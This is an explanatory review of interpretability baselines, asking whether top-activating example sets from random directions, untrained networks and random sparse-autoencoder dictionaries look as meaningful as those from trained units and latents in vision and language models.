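# Interpretable-looking example sets from random directions and untrained networks

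## What is an exemplar set, and what would a fair baseline be?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, but nobody specifies what each part of the network is for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out afterwards. One of their oldest methods is to pick a part of the network, find the inputs in a dataset that activate it most, and compare them. If they all show white flowers, the natural conclusion is that the part detects white flowers.

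Coherent sets also appear where that conclusion looks doubtful. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them using random directions, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found high interpretability scores in language models with random weights. A coherent set's value as evidence therefore depends on what else could have produced it. For language models, most of the evidence on that question comes from open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

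### From activations to example sets

A layer turns each input into a vector of numbers called an activation. Each coordinate of that vector corresponds to one unit, or neuron. A direction is any vector in the same space. An input's score along a direction is the dot product of its activation and the direction, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

In an invented layer with three units, input A has activation (2, 0, 1). Its score on unit 1 is the first number, 2. Its score along the direction v = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) is 2 × 2/3 + 0 × (−1/3) + 1 × 2/3 = 2. A unit is a special case of a direction. Unit 1 is (1, 0, 0), which keeps only the first number. The dataset has four other inputs.

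| Input | Activation | Score on unit 1 | Score along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| B | (0, 3, 1) | 0 | −1/3 |
| C | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 1/3 |
| D | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | 5/3 |
| E | (0, 1, 4) | 0 | 7/3 |

An exemplar set consists of the inputs with the highest scores in such a column. If the set holds two inputs, unit 1 gives D and A, while v gives E and A. Doubling v would double every score in its column without changing their order, so only the direction of v matters. Every direction, however arbitrary, has two top-scoring inputs, so the procedure always returns a set.

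Szegedy and colleagues wrote the same procedure as x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), e_i⟩, where φ(x) is the activation for image x, e_i is the vector for unit i, and the search runs over images not used in training. They displayed images at or near the maximum. Replacing only e_i with a random vector v gives the exemplar set of a random direction.

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a layer produces a separate activation for each token. An exemplar for a language model is therefore a short passage with the high-scoring tokens marked. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through their models and picked 40 passages of 32 tokens for each element they studied.

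An exemplar set shows the extreme end of a distribution, which may or may not resemble the rest, so the choice of passages affects the description. In one case, the highest-scoring passages all concerned buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, while passages from the whole range of activation also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The description written from the top passages alone was tidier but less accurate, scoring 0.80 on one of the tests explained below, against 0.95 for the broader description. Sampling more widely can also make a description worse. The top passages for another element had an obvious theme, food and leftovers, but the wider sample produced a confused description about prepositions and articles that scored close to guessing.

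### Sparse autoencoders and automatic scoring

Single units often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. This works because few features are present at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) writes this as x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + … + a_m f_m. Here x is an activation with n coordinates, the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than n, and nearly all the a's are zero for any given input.

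A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It has a large dictionary of elements called latents. Each latent j has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector d_j, which it adds to the reconstruction when active. In the simplest version, the latent's activation is z_j = max(0, e_j · x + b_j), where e_j is now the encoder vector and b_j is a learned offset. The reconstruction is the sum of the z_j d_j plus a constant vector. Training minimises the squared error between x and its reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the z's, which pushes most of them to zero. Some designs have no penalty and keep only the k largest z's.

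The encoder step is the dot-product score again, with a cut-off. Give a latent the encoder vector v from the table and an offset of −1, and its activations are 4/3 for E, 1 for A, 2/3 for D and zero for B and C. (Where only the k largest survive, a latent's activity also depends on how the others score.)

Researchers usually report an SAE's reconstruction quality as explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean.

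There are too many exemplar sets for anyone to read them all. The dictionary that Korznikov and colleagues trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, has 73,728 latents. Researchers therefore use language models to interpret them. One model is given the passages that activate a latent and writes a short explanation. Another model uses the explanation to predict where the latent is active, and the auto-interpretability score measures how well it does this.

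Paulo and colleagues introduced the two versions of that test that matter here. In detection, the scoring model reads whole passages and picks out those that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the right ones are. Their prompts illustrate both with an explanation about American football positions, specifically the tight end. In detection, the correct answer is yes for a passage that mentions "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no for one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, a passage with "tight end" marked is correct, while one about offensive line coaches with "about" and "men" marked is wrong, even though its subject is football.

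Fuzzing and detection can give different results for the same explanation. One latent in Gemma 2 9B had an explanation about verbs that link a subject to additional information. That explanation scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It was good enough for recognising a marked "is" but too vague for predicting which sentences containing "is" would activate the latent. An explanation that identifies little more than the right token can therefore score high on fuzzing.

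Guessing gives about 0.5 on either test. In the same experiments, explanations assigned to latents at random had a median score of 0.51 on both. An SAE with random, untrained weights scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained one. Some later work, including Heap and colleagues', reports AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the scoring model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing again gives 0.5.

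### Three claims that one set of examples can suggest

Suppose the top ten passages for a latent are all about deadlines, and a researcher writes that the latent "represents deadlines". That sentence can be read as three different claims.

The most modest claim is that the latent is active on passages about deadlines in this dataset. Another is that training produced this pattern, so an untrained copy of the network would not show it. The most ambitious claim is that the network's later layers use this latent when the model deals with deadlines, so changing its value would change what the model writes.

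Even the claim that a neuron responds to a concept is stronger than it looks. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues take it to mean that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. A top-ten list cannot establish "all", because it leaves out every deadline that scored low, and it gives little evidence for "only". The researchers separately tested whether the model uses the neuron as described, by replacing the neuron's value with its value on a different input and checking whether the model's behaviour changed as the explanation predicted. The explanations came from a collection that GPT-4 had written for 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

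A model can also use a latent whose exemplar set is unreadable. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that, when active, makes the model produce words related to reputation, though the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Among the latents they tested, those with low fuzzing scores had a slight tendency to have more explicable effects on the output. A researcher who discarded every latent with an unreadable exemplar set would lose some of those whose function is easiest to state.

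*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for the general error of measuring one quantity and making a claim about another. In its standard example, a researcher shows that a simple classifier can read a concept from a network's activations, then reports that the network computes the concept.

### Four baselines

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized the field for relying too heavily on intuitions built from individual examples, and asked for hypotheses that evidence could disprove. One way to test such a hypothesis is with a null baseline. The researcher runs the same analysis on something that lacks the claimed property and checks whether the result looks different.

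The title of *The Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 neuroscience study. Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. A dead fish makes a good null because everyone agrees that it has no brain activity to detect.

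For exemplar sets, four replacements do similar work.

| Baseline | What chance supplies | What stays real | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | The direction | Trained network, dataset | This unit or latent is special among directions |
| Untrained network | The weights | Architecture, dataset | Training put the pattern there |
| Random dictionary | The SAE's encoder or decoder vectors | Trained network, dataset | The SAE has learned the network's own features |
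| Noise embeddings | The vectors that stand for tokens | Trained weights in the layers above | The latent responds to a pattern in the text at all |

If a random direction's top images all show white flowers, then the direction does respond to white flowers in that dataset. But this result weakens the idea that training singled out one unit to detect them, because any direction would have worked.

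Heap and colleagues used three versions of an untrained network, all based on Pythia, an open family of models whose developers published the weights from before training began. The first version uses those initial weights. The second, the re-randomized model, replaces each trained weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. This is arguably a fairer comparison than the initial weights, since training changes the scale of the weights, and scale affects how activations grow from layer to layer. The third keeps the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens on entry to the network) and the trained matrix that turns the final layer back into token predictions, and re-randomizes everything else. Trained embeddings already contain a good deal of information about which words resemble each other, so a latent in this version may be readable because of training, without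 any contribution from the layers above the embeddings.

A random dictionary tests the effect of the SAE's training instead of the network's. Korznikov and colleagues built three of these frozen baselines. The first fixes the decoder vectors at random values and trains the rest. The second is less strict and lets each decoder vector move, but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above, which is an angle of at most about 37 degrees. The third fixes the encoder vectors at random values, so chance decides which inputs score high on each latent, and training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. If the usual measures identify SAEs that have found the network's own features, an ordinary SAE should beat all three by a wide margin.

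The noise baseline checks the scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues kept the trained network but drew a new Gaussian noise vector for every token occurrence, so "deadline" had a different vector each time it appeared. The activations then don't depend on which words are in the passage, so explanations should score at chance. If they scored well, the problem would be in the explaining and scoring models.

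None of these baselines tests whether the network uses a direction unless the researcher also intervenes on the network. If a baseline does as well as the direction or network being studied, the examples no longer support the claim under test, though the claim may still be true. If the baseline does worse, the researcher has ruled out one alternative explanation, but others may remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists more possible baselines, such as networks with only one block of layers reset, randomly rotated activations and half-trained checkpoints. Each isolates a different possible source of the result.

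A single random draw is also a poor comparison because it might be a lucky one. With B draws from the baseline, a simple ranking test can't give a p-value smaller than 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 draws.

### The ancestor: randomised weights and saliency maps

The best-known precedent for the untrained-network baseline comes from work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the classifier. They used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In some runs they randomised the weights from the top layer downwards until the whole network was random, and in others they randomised one layer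 at a time while the rest kept their trained weights. In a separate test, they trained networks on scrambled labels. These networks memorised the false labels to better than 95% accuracy, so they learned nothing true about how images relate to classes.

Plain gradient maps, which show how sensitive the class score is to small changes in each pixel, changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. So did GradCAM maps, which use gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp maps, which discard negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed however much of the network was random. The same was true of Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps together. Maps that look the same without the learned weights can't help anyone debug those weights.

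Integrated Gradients and the simpler product of gradient and input gave a mixed result that is closer to the problem with exemplar sets. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception had been reset, but the signs of the values scrambled almost at once, and the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. The outline survives because these methods multiply something by the image itself. When a digit sits on a black background of zeros, the product is zero everywhere in the background whatever the gradient, so the digit's shape shows in the map. Adebayo and colleagues made the same point with an edge detector, which involves no trained model and produces pictures strikingly like some saliency maps.

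Later work qualified the verdict on particular methods and found that the choices made in setting up a baseline can decide the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed on purpose-built tasks in which each image showed several objects but only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights, but that the results also depended on how the weights were randomised.

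The test must be adapted for exemplar sets. A saliency check asks whether two maps of the same image differ. Two exemplar sets are bound to differ, since unit 7 of a re-randomized network has no reason to pick the same photographs as unit 7 of the original. The test must therefore compare how coherent the two sets are, which requires a person or a model to judge coherence. If the untrained network's sets are just as coherent, their coherence is no evidence of training, although the examples still depend on the weights.

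## Do images picked by random directions look as meaningful as those picked by single units?

A researcher who displays the top images for unit 7 assumes that unit 7 is a sensible thing to study. The layer's activations could equally well be described along other axes, and those axes would have top images too. Szegedy and colleagues tested this assumption in the first half of their paper. (The second half is about adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network misclassifies them.)

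### Rows of digits and photographs

The argmax search used the same held-out images for the unit vectors e_i and the random vectors v. The network never trained on those images, so a coherent row of them can't be a group of memorised training examples.

The first network classified handwritten MNIST digits, and the search ran over the MNIST test set. The paper calls this network convolutional, but the only MNIST architectures it lists are a fully connected network and a classifier built on an autoencoder. The second network was AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and the search ran over the ImageNet validation set.

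Szegedy and colleagues show four rows of MNIST digits picked by units and four picked by random directions. The captions mostly describe strokes. One unit's row mixes zeros, fives and sixes, captioned as sharing a round lower stroke, and another unit's digits share a straight diagonal stroke. The digits in one random direction's row share a loop at the lower left, and those in another share a round stroke at the top. A reader could not tell from these descriptions which figure came from the units. The AlexNet figures show rows of photographs, and the researchers judged that the images in each row shared many semantic properties, whether a unit or a random direction had picked them.

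Szegedy et al. (2013) concluded that the whole space of activations, rather than individual units, holds the semantic information in a network's high layers. Rotating the space changes the coordinates of activations but preserves the distances and angles between them. If meaning lies in those distances and angles, the choice of axes doesn't matter. Szegedy et al. compared this with word embeddings, in which directions encode relations between words and single coordinates are unlikely to mean anything by themselves.

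### What a few rows can establish

Szegedy and colleagues make their claim about "any random direction" but show only a handful of rows of images. They don't report how many directions they looked at or how they chose which ones to print. They also had no blind raters and no score for coherence, so small differences in coherence between rows can't be measured.

Someone who can name any stroke and join two descriptions with "or" could probably find a caption for many sets of ten digits. For example, one unit's caption is "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction's is "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". Ten digits drawn at random from the test set would have been an easy control, and an untrained network would have been another, but the experiment includes neither.

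If careful raters had confirmed that the two sets of images look equally meaningful, that would count against units being a special set of axes, but it would not make the examples meaningless. It also wouldn't show what training contributes, because both sets of images came from the same trained network. Szegedy and colleagues note that this kind of inspection covers only a subset of inputs and doesn't explain how the network behaves on the rest.

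Offert (2017) went further in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, citing the result while questioning whether human terms can describe a network's internal states at all. The experiment gives little support to that doubt, because human terms described the random directions as readily as they described the units.

### Counting concept detectors before and after a rotation

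The main reply came four years later, when Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with a score in *Network Dissection*. They reasoned that if units are no more meaningful than other directions, swapping the units for random directions should change which concepts appear but not how many.

To count concepts, they assembled Broden, a collection of images with human labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, such as those showing a lamp, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

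A convolutional unit produces a map of activations for each image, with one value per position. Bau and colleagues scored each unit as follows:

1. Collect the unit's maps for every image and find the threshold that only 0.5% of all positions exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled by the number that are either. This ratio, summed over the dataset, is the intersection over union (IoU).
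4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

A layer's total is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten units that detect lamps add one to it.

The 0.04 threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 5,000 pixels and lamps also cover 5,000, an overlap of 385 pixels meets it, which is under 8% of what the unit marked. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

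Human raters also checked the labels. They saw 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, people had already found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple colours and textures. The score is therefore most trustworthy in the layer where the rotation test took place.

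For that test, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They drew a random 256 × 256 rotation matrix Q and replaced each activation f(x) with Qf(x). Each coordinate of Qf(x) is the score of f(x) along one of 256 random directions, all at right angles to each other. They ran the same scoring procedure on the new coordinates and found 80% fewer unique detectors. The number of unique detectors fell gradually as they rotated the axes further towards their random positions.

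The rotation removes no information, because Qᵀ undoes Q. If g is the rest of the network, g(Qᵀr) gives the same output for the rotated activation r as g gives for the original. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the work, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) confirmed that layers trained on rotated activations also perform about as well. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier and retrained the three layers above them. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both lost detectors, so the original drop was not due to one unlucky matrix.

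This is much better evidence than the rows of images, and it counts heavily against the idea that units and random directions are interchangeable in these networks. But the score counts distinct concepts, so fifty rotated directions that all matched grass would add only one. Losing 80% of the unique detectors therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the directions became unreadable. The score also depends on which concepts Broden labels. A direction that picks out round things at the upper right of a picture isn't counted, because Broden has no label for that, and most of the MNIST captions describe patterns like this. The units' advantage may be largest for things that have common names.

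### How both results can hold

For each of five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best unit with the best direction after rotation. For most of the concepts, the unit had both the higher IoU and the more convincing top patches. For heads, the rotated direction's top patches looked so consistent that someone who saw only them would have called it a head detector, yet its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the unit's.

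To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose that heads cover 5,000 pixels of a dataset, and that a unit and a random direction each mark 5,000 pixels. Suppose also that the ten highest-scoring patches for each are heads.

| | Unit | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Marked pixels on heads | 1,000 | 300 |
| Marked pixels elsewhere | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| Head pixels left unmarked | 4,000 | 4,700 |
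| IoU | 1,000 / 9,000 = 0.11 | 300 / 9,700 = 0.03 |

The unit passes the 0.04 threshold and the random direction fails it, though their exemplar sets would look equally good. Similar images tend to have similar activations, so an arbitrary direction that gives one head a very high score will often give several others high scores too. This is enough to fill a row of ten, but not to separate most of the heads in the dataset from other images.

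With 10,000 images and 100 positions in each map, the top 0.5% of activations covers 5,000 positions, while a row of ten images shows only the ten highest peaks. IoU also penalises a direction for the heads it misses, which a display of top images cannot do. But Bau and colleagues used the lower 99.5% of activations only to record what the unit had missed, so a unit that passes their test may still respond moderately to many other things.

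*Feature Visualization* (2017), which mostly studies images synthesised to activate parts of the image classifier GoogLeNet, reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single units do. It describes this as broadly consistent with both results. However, it gives no rates, and the researchers hand-picked the random directions in its illustration because they were interpretable.

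### Later tests of vision models

Later work automated the judgement of top images, but the usual comparison was with something other than random directions.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored a direction by the average similarity between its top five images. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by their features in another trained image network. To test whether LPIPS tracks human perception, they applied it to an earlier experiment in which people saw a unit's top images and guessed which of two new images would also strongly activate that unit. LPIPS predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet50 classifier, with an AUROC of up to 0.71, and less well in later ones.

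Klindt and colleagues then compared the 256 units in an early layer of another ResNet50, trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with 256 directions found by clustering the layer's activations. The cluster directions had more similar top images. They also kept their advantage when the guessing task used images from nearer the middle of the activation range, although the task became harder for both. Clustering finds where activations bunch together, so these directions are far from random. The result still limits what follows from *Network Dissection*, because units can do better than random directions but worse than directions chosen with some care.

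In another experiment, closer to the original question, they added the standardised activations of every pair of units in a layer and compared the sum's similarity score with that of the better unit in the pair. Most sums did worse, as one would expect if mixing units blurs what they respond to, but a good fraction did better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the sums, because a direction as good as a typical unit would usually do worse than the better of two units.

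Two more recent scoring methods would suit a direct comparison of random directions and single units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures how alike a unit's images are across a large dataset, weighting each image by how strongly it activates the unit. This avoids a fixed cutoff, such as the top five or ten images, which suits some units better than others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives a vision-language model a grid of a unit's top 20 images, with heatmaps of where the unit was active, and has it judge whether the images share one visual feature or several unrelated ones. The study uses this method to compare "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other networks, with units that lack such counterparts, 100 at a time over five trials.

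That comparison can show whether some units are more coherent than others, but not whether units in general are more coherent than random directions. Replacing the second group with random directions would repeat the 2013 experiment with a judge that doesn't know where the images came from, and would take little extra work.

### Are units a privileged basis?

A network has a privileged basis when something about it makes one set of axes different from all others. A purely linear network has none, because the next layer can undo any rotation. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation for why real networks differ. Most apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which encourages features that work independently of each other to line up with units.

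For example, the common function ReLU replaces negative coordinates with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the same vector is first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The rotation preserves the vector's length, but ReLU then removes all the information in it. So the placement of features relative to the units matters during training. The rotation in *Network Dissection* was harmless to performance only because it came after the nonlinear step and the next layer could reverse it.

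*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tests this explanation using new activation functions that favour a different set of axes. After training, the activations clustered around those axes only, which suggests that units are special because of the activation function and not because they are units. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) provides a cleaner random baseline on simpler data. The researchers trained networks on inputs from 25 artificial clusters and found neurons that specialised in particular clusters. When they randomised the directions of each neuron's weights but kept their size, effectively no neurons reached the same level of specialisation. The result makes alignment with units more plausible in image models, but it doesn't measure it there, because the inputs had a tidy structure that photographs lack.

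Training choices can also weaken the alignment. Bau and colleagues found far fewer unique detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training, even though its accuracy was slightly higher (50.5% against about 50.0%). They suspected that the rescaling lets the axes rotate more easily as the network learns, but did not test this.

A unit in a privileged basis can have more than one meaning. Black and colleagues show a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 whose top images mix dog noses with metal poles, and possibly boats. Such a unit may still align better with recognisable features than a random mixture of every unit in the layer.

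de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how much better, though in language models. They took 12 models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters and asked whether different models arrive at the same axes. For each unit in one model, they found the best-correlated unit in another on some sentences, then measured the correlation on different sentences. They repeated this after applying gradual random rotations like those in *Network Dissection*. The average correlation fell from 0.27 with the original axes to 0.25 after a full rotation. The drop was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models.

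Rotation also weakened the match between single units and brain scans of people reading the same sentences, by about 17% in one dataset and 27% in another. It weakened the match with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness too. But de Varda and colleagues found rotations that gave better matches than the original axes, so they call the axes "partially canonical". They report that Khosla and colleagues (2026), whose matching procedure they borrowed, had already found the original axes of vision and hearing networks to be more alike across systems than randomly rotated ones.

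The fall in average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25 is much smaller than the 80% loss of concept detectors in AlexNet, but the two results come from different networks and use different measures. A small loss of alignment lowers an average correlation only slightly, whereas it can greatly reduce the number of units above a threshold if many of them were only just above it. The 80% drop in detectors is therefore a poor guide to how much less readable a typical random direction is.

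## Do random directions in language models also yield readable examples?

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested this directly by showing people a language model's example sentences for random directions and for units, without telling them how the sentences were chosen. They also showed people sentences drawn at random, a control missing from Szegedy and colleagues' image experiment. People found patterns for random directions about as often as for units, and far more often than in the randomly drawn sets.

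Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. For each sentence, they kept one vector of 768 numbers, the final-layer activation of a special token that stands for the whole sentence. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

### One unit, three meanings

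Among the Quora questions, the top sentences for unit 221 are questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. A researcher who looked only at these questions would probably conclude that the unit detects questions about songs, or perhaps this way of phrasing a question.

The top sentences from the question-answering passages all begin with a date. In them, Everton football club discusses a new stadium in June 2006, an RAF pilot rams a German bomber in September 1940, and Queen's manager announces a record contract in August 2010. In the top sentences from the novels, people take things out: a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket, a walkie-talkie from a coat.

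Unit 221 wasn't unusual. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit. Unit 221 scores high on questions about songs in the Quora collection, but it is a mistake to generalize this beyond that collection. Reading the Quora sentences more carefully would not have exposed the mistake.

### What the annotators saw

Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Any property shared by at least three sentences, such as subject, wording or length, counted as a pattern.

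| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The last row shows that people don't simply see patterns everywhere. It also shows that a single reader is unreliable. Counting each person's verdict separately, the annotators found a pattern in about a third of the random sets. They also differed a lot, with one recording 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

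*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the experiment had no confidence intervals. The 95% intervals calculated from the counts are roughly 61% to 91% for units and 66% to 91% for random directions. The data therefore can't rule out a gap of 20 percentage points in favor of either group, although both rates are clearly higher than the rate for random sentences. The rates also depended on the text. In the novels, both annotators found a pattern in only three of six sets for units and two of six for random directions.

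### Why a new dataset brings a new pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier that identified a sentence's collection from its activation with high accuracy. Each collection occupies its own region of the space, so the Quora sentences furthest along a direction are in a different region from the Wikipedia sentences furthest along it. There is no particular reason to expect the two groups to share a subject.

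The researchers also looked beyond the top ten. They divided each collection into five equal groups by score on a unit, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance would produce a steady trend for 1.7% of unit–word pairs. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four. Chance would almost never produce four steady trends for the same pair, so some units are consistently connected with some words across collections. But most of the connections found in one collection don't extend to the others.

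The choice of text still matters in much larger models. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, tested exemplar sets on Qwen3.6-27B using directions whose meaning they already knew. For each of 334 concepts, the direction was the difference between the model's average activations on 48 texts that expressed the concept and 48 that didn't. They then searched 10 million tokens of web text for the eight passages that best matched each direction, and asked another language model to pick the concept from ten options.

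With the web passages, the judge was right 61% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It was right 99% of the time when it saw eight new texts known to express the concept, and 96% of the time on passages written by a model trained to produce text that activates a given direction. The task itself was easy, so the lower score came from the web passages. These directions were meaningful by construction, so the experiment doesn't test how readable random ones are, but it shows that a top-scoring set can fail to reveal the meaning of a direction that has one.

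### Automatic scores for random directions

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) produced the GPT-2 XL explanations discussed earlier and scored them by simulation. In this version of the auto-interpretability score, a model predicts each token's activation from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation was no help.

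Bills and colleagues also searched for directions with better explanations than units have. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the search started from random directions and alternated between writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the explanation. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for units in the same layer. The search moved the directions far from their random starting points, so this result is not a baseline for random directions. It does show that some directions other than units have very good explanations, and that researchers can find them by searching for high scores.

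In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared SAE latents with random directions. They mainly studied the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The residual stream is the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. They scored 150 SAE latents per layer against equal numbers of units, random directions, and directions from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard statistical methods. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA finds those along which the distribution of activations looks least like a bell curve.

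For each latent or direction, Cunningham and colleagues measured activations on 50,000 64-token fragments of web text and took the 20 with the highest activations. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five of these. GPT-3.5 then predicted the activations on five more of the top fragments and five random ones. The researchers call this "top-and-random" scoring.

In the early layers, the latents had far higher average scores than any of the alternatives. Their lead shrank with depth. They were level with ICA in layer 4 and barely ahead of the alternatives in layer 5, the last layer. The units of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, which matches what the annotators found in BERT.

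Individual scores vary widely around the averages. The first five latents in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. A poor explanation can also cause a low score. An earlier post from the same project, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, describes a latent that scored 0.38 when GPT-4 explained it as the dollar sign. In one fragment, its activation was 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$", and close to zero on the text between them, so "currency symbols" would have been a better explanation.

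Latents have cut-offs that silence weak activations, while a random direction stays active on a large share of all text. To test whether this difference explained the latents' higher scores, the post's author gave random directions a cut-off of similar size, using the units inside one of Pythia-70M's layers. The random directions' scores hardly improved. Latents without their cut-offs still beat random directions on top-and-random text, although they became almost useless for predicting activations in random text. The latents' advantage on top-and-random text therefore came mostly from the directions the SAE had learned.

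### How the choice of passages changes the score

Suppose a random direction scores highest on passages about stadiums and somewhat lower on a wide range of unrelated text. Given five of the stadium passages, the explaining model outputs "stadiums". If the test uses only other top-scoring passages, the explanation looks right, because those passages are also about stadiums and the test omits the unrelated text. This helps random directions more than latents, because a latent with a cut-off is inactive on most text, so the test omits less of its activity.

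*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes a test of whether a score detects concepts that are too broad. The test starts with a correct concept and adds random inputs until the concept covers twice as many. The concept still includes everything it should, but half of what it includes is now wrong, so a sound score should fall. A yes-or-no score based only on top passages can't fall, because the concept still covers all of them. Simulation is less prone to this problem because it must also predict which tokens within a passage are active.

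In *SAE-Audit*, Shen (2026) had a language model write passages to match a feature's name, then measured how often the feature was strongly active on them. Units and random directions were active on almost any text, so they scored between 36% and 66% even on passages written for a different feature's name. SAE latents scored 2% to 4% on the wrong passages. Shen therefore replaced the measure with one that compares a feature's activation on passages written for its own name with its activation on those written for other names.

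Adding random passages to a test can show that an explanation is wrong, but it can also inflate the score. The post reports such inflation in layer 2 of Pythia-70M's residual stream, where the latents' top-and-random scores were no higher than the units', and the units scored much higher than random directions. Some units activated strongly throughout any fragment made up mostly of numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values" separated those fragments from random ones without predicting anything about the tokens inside them.

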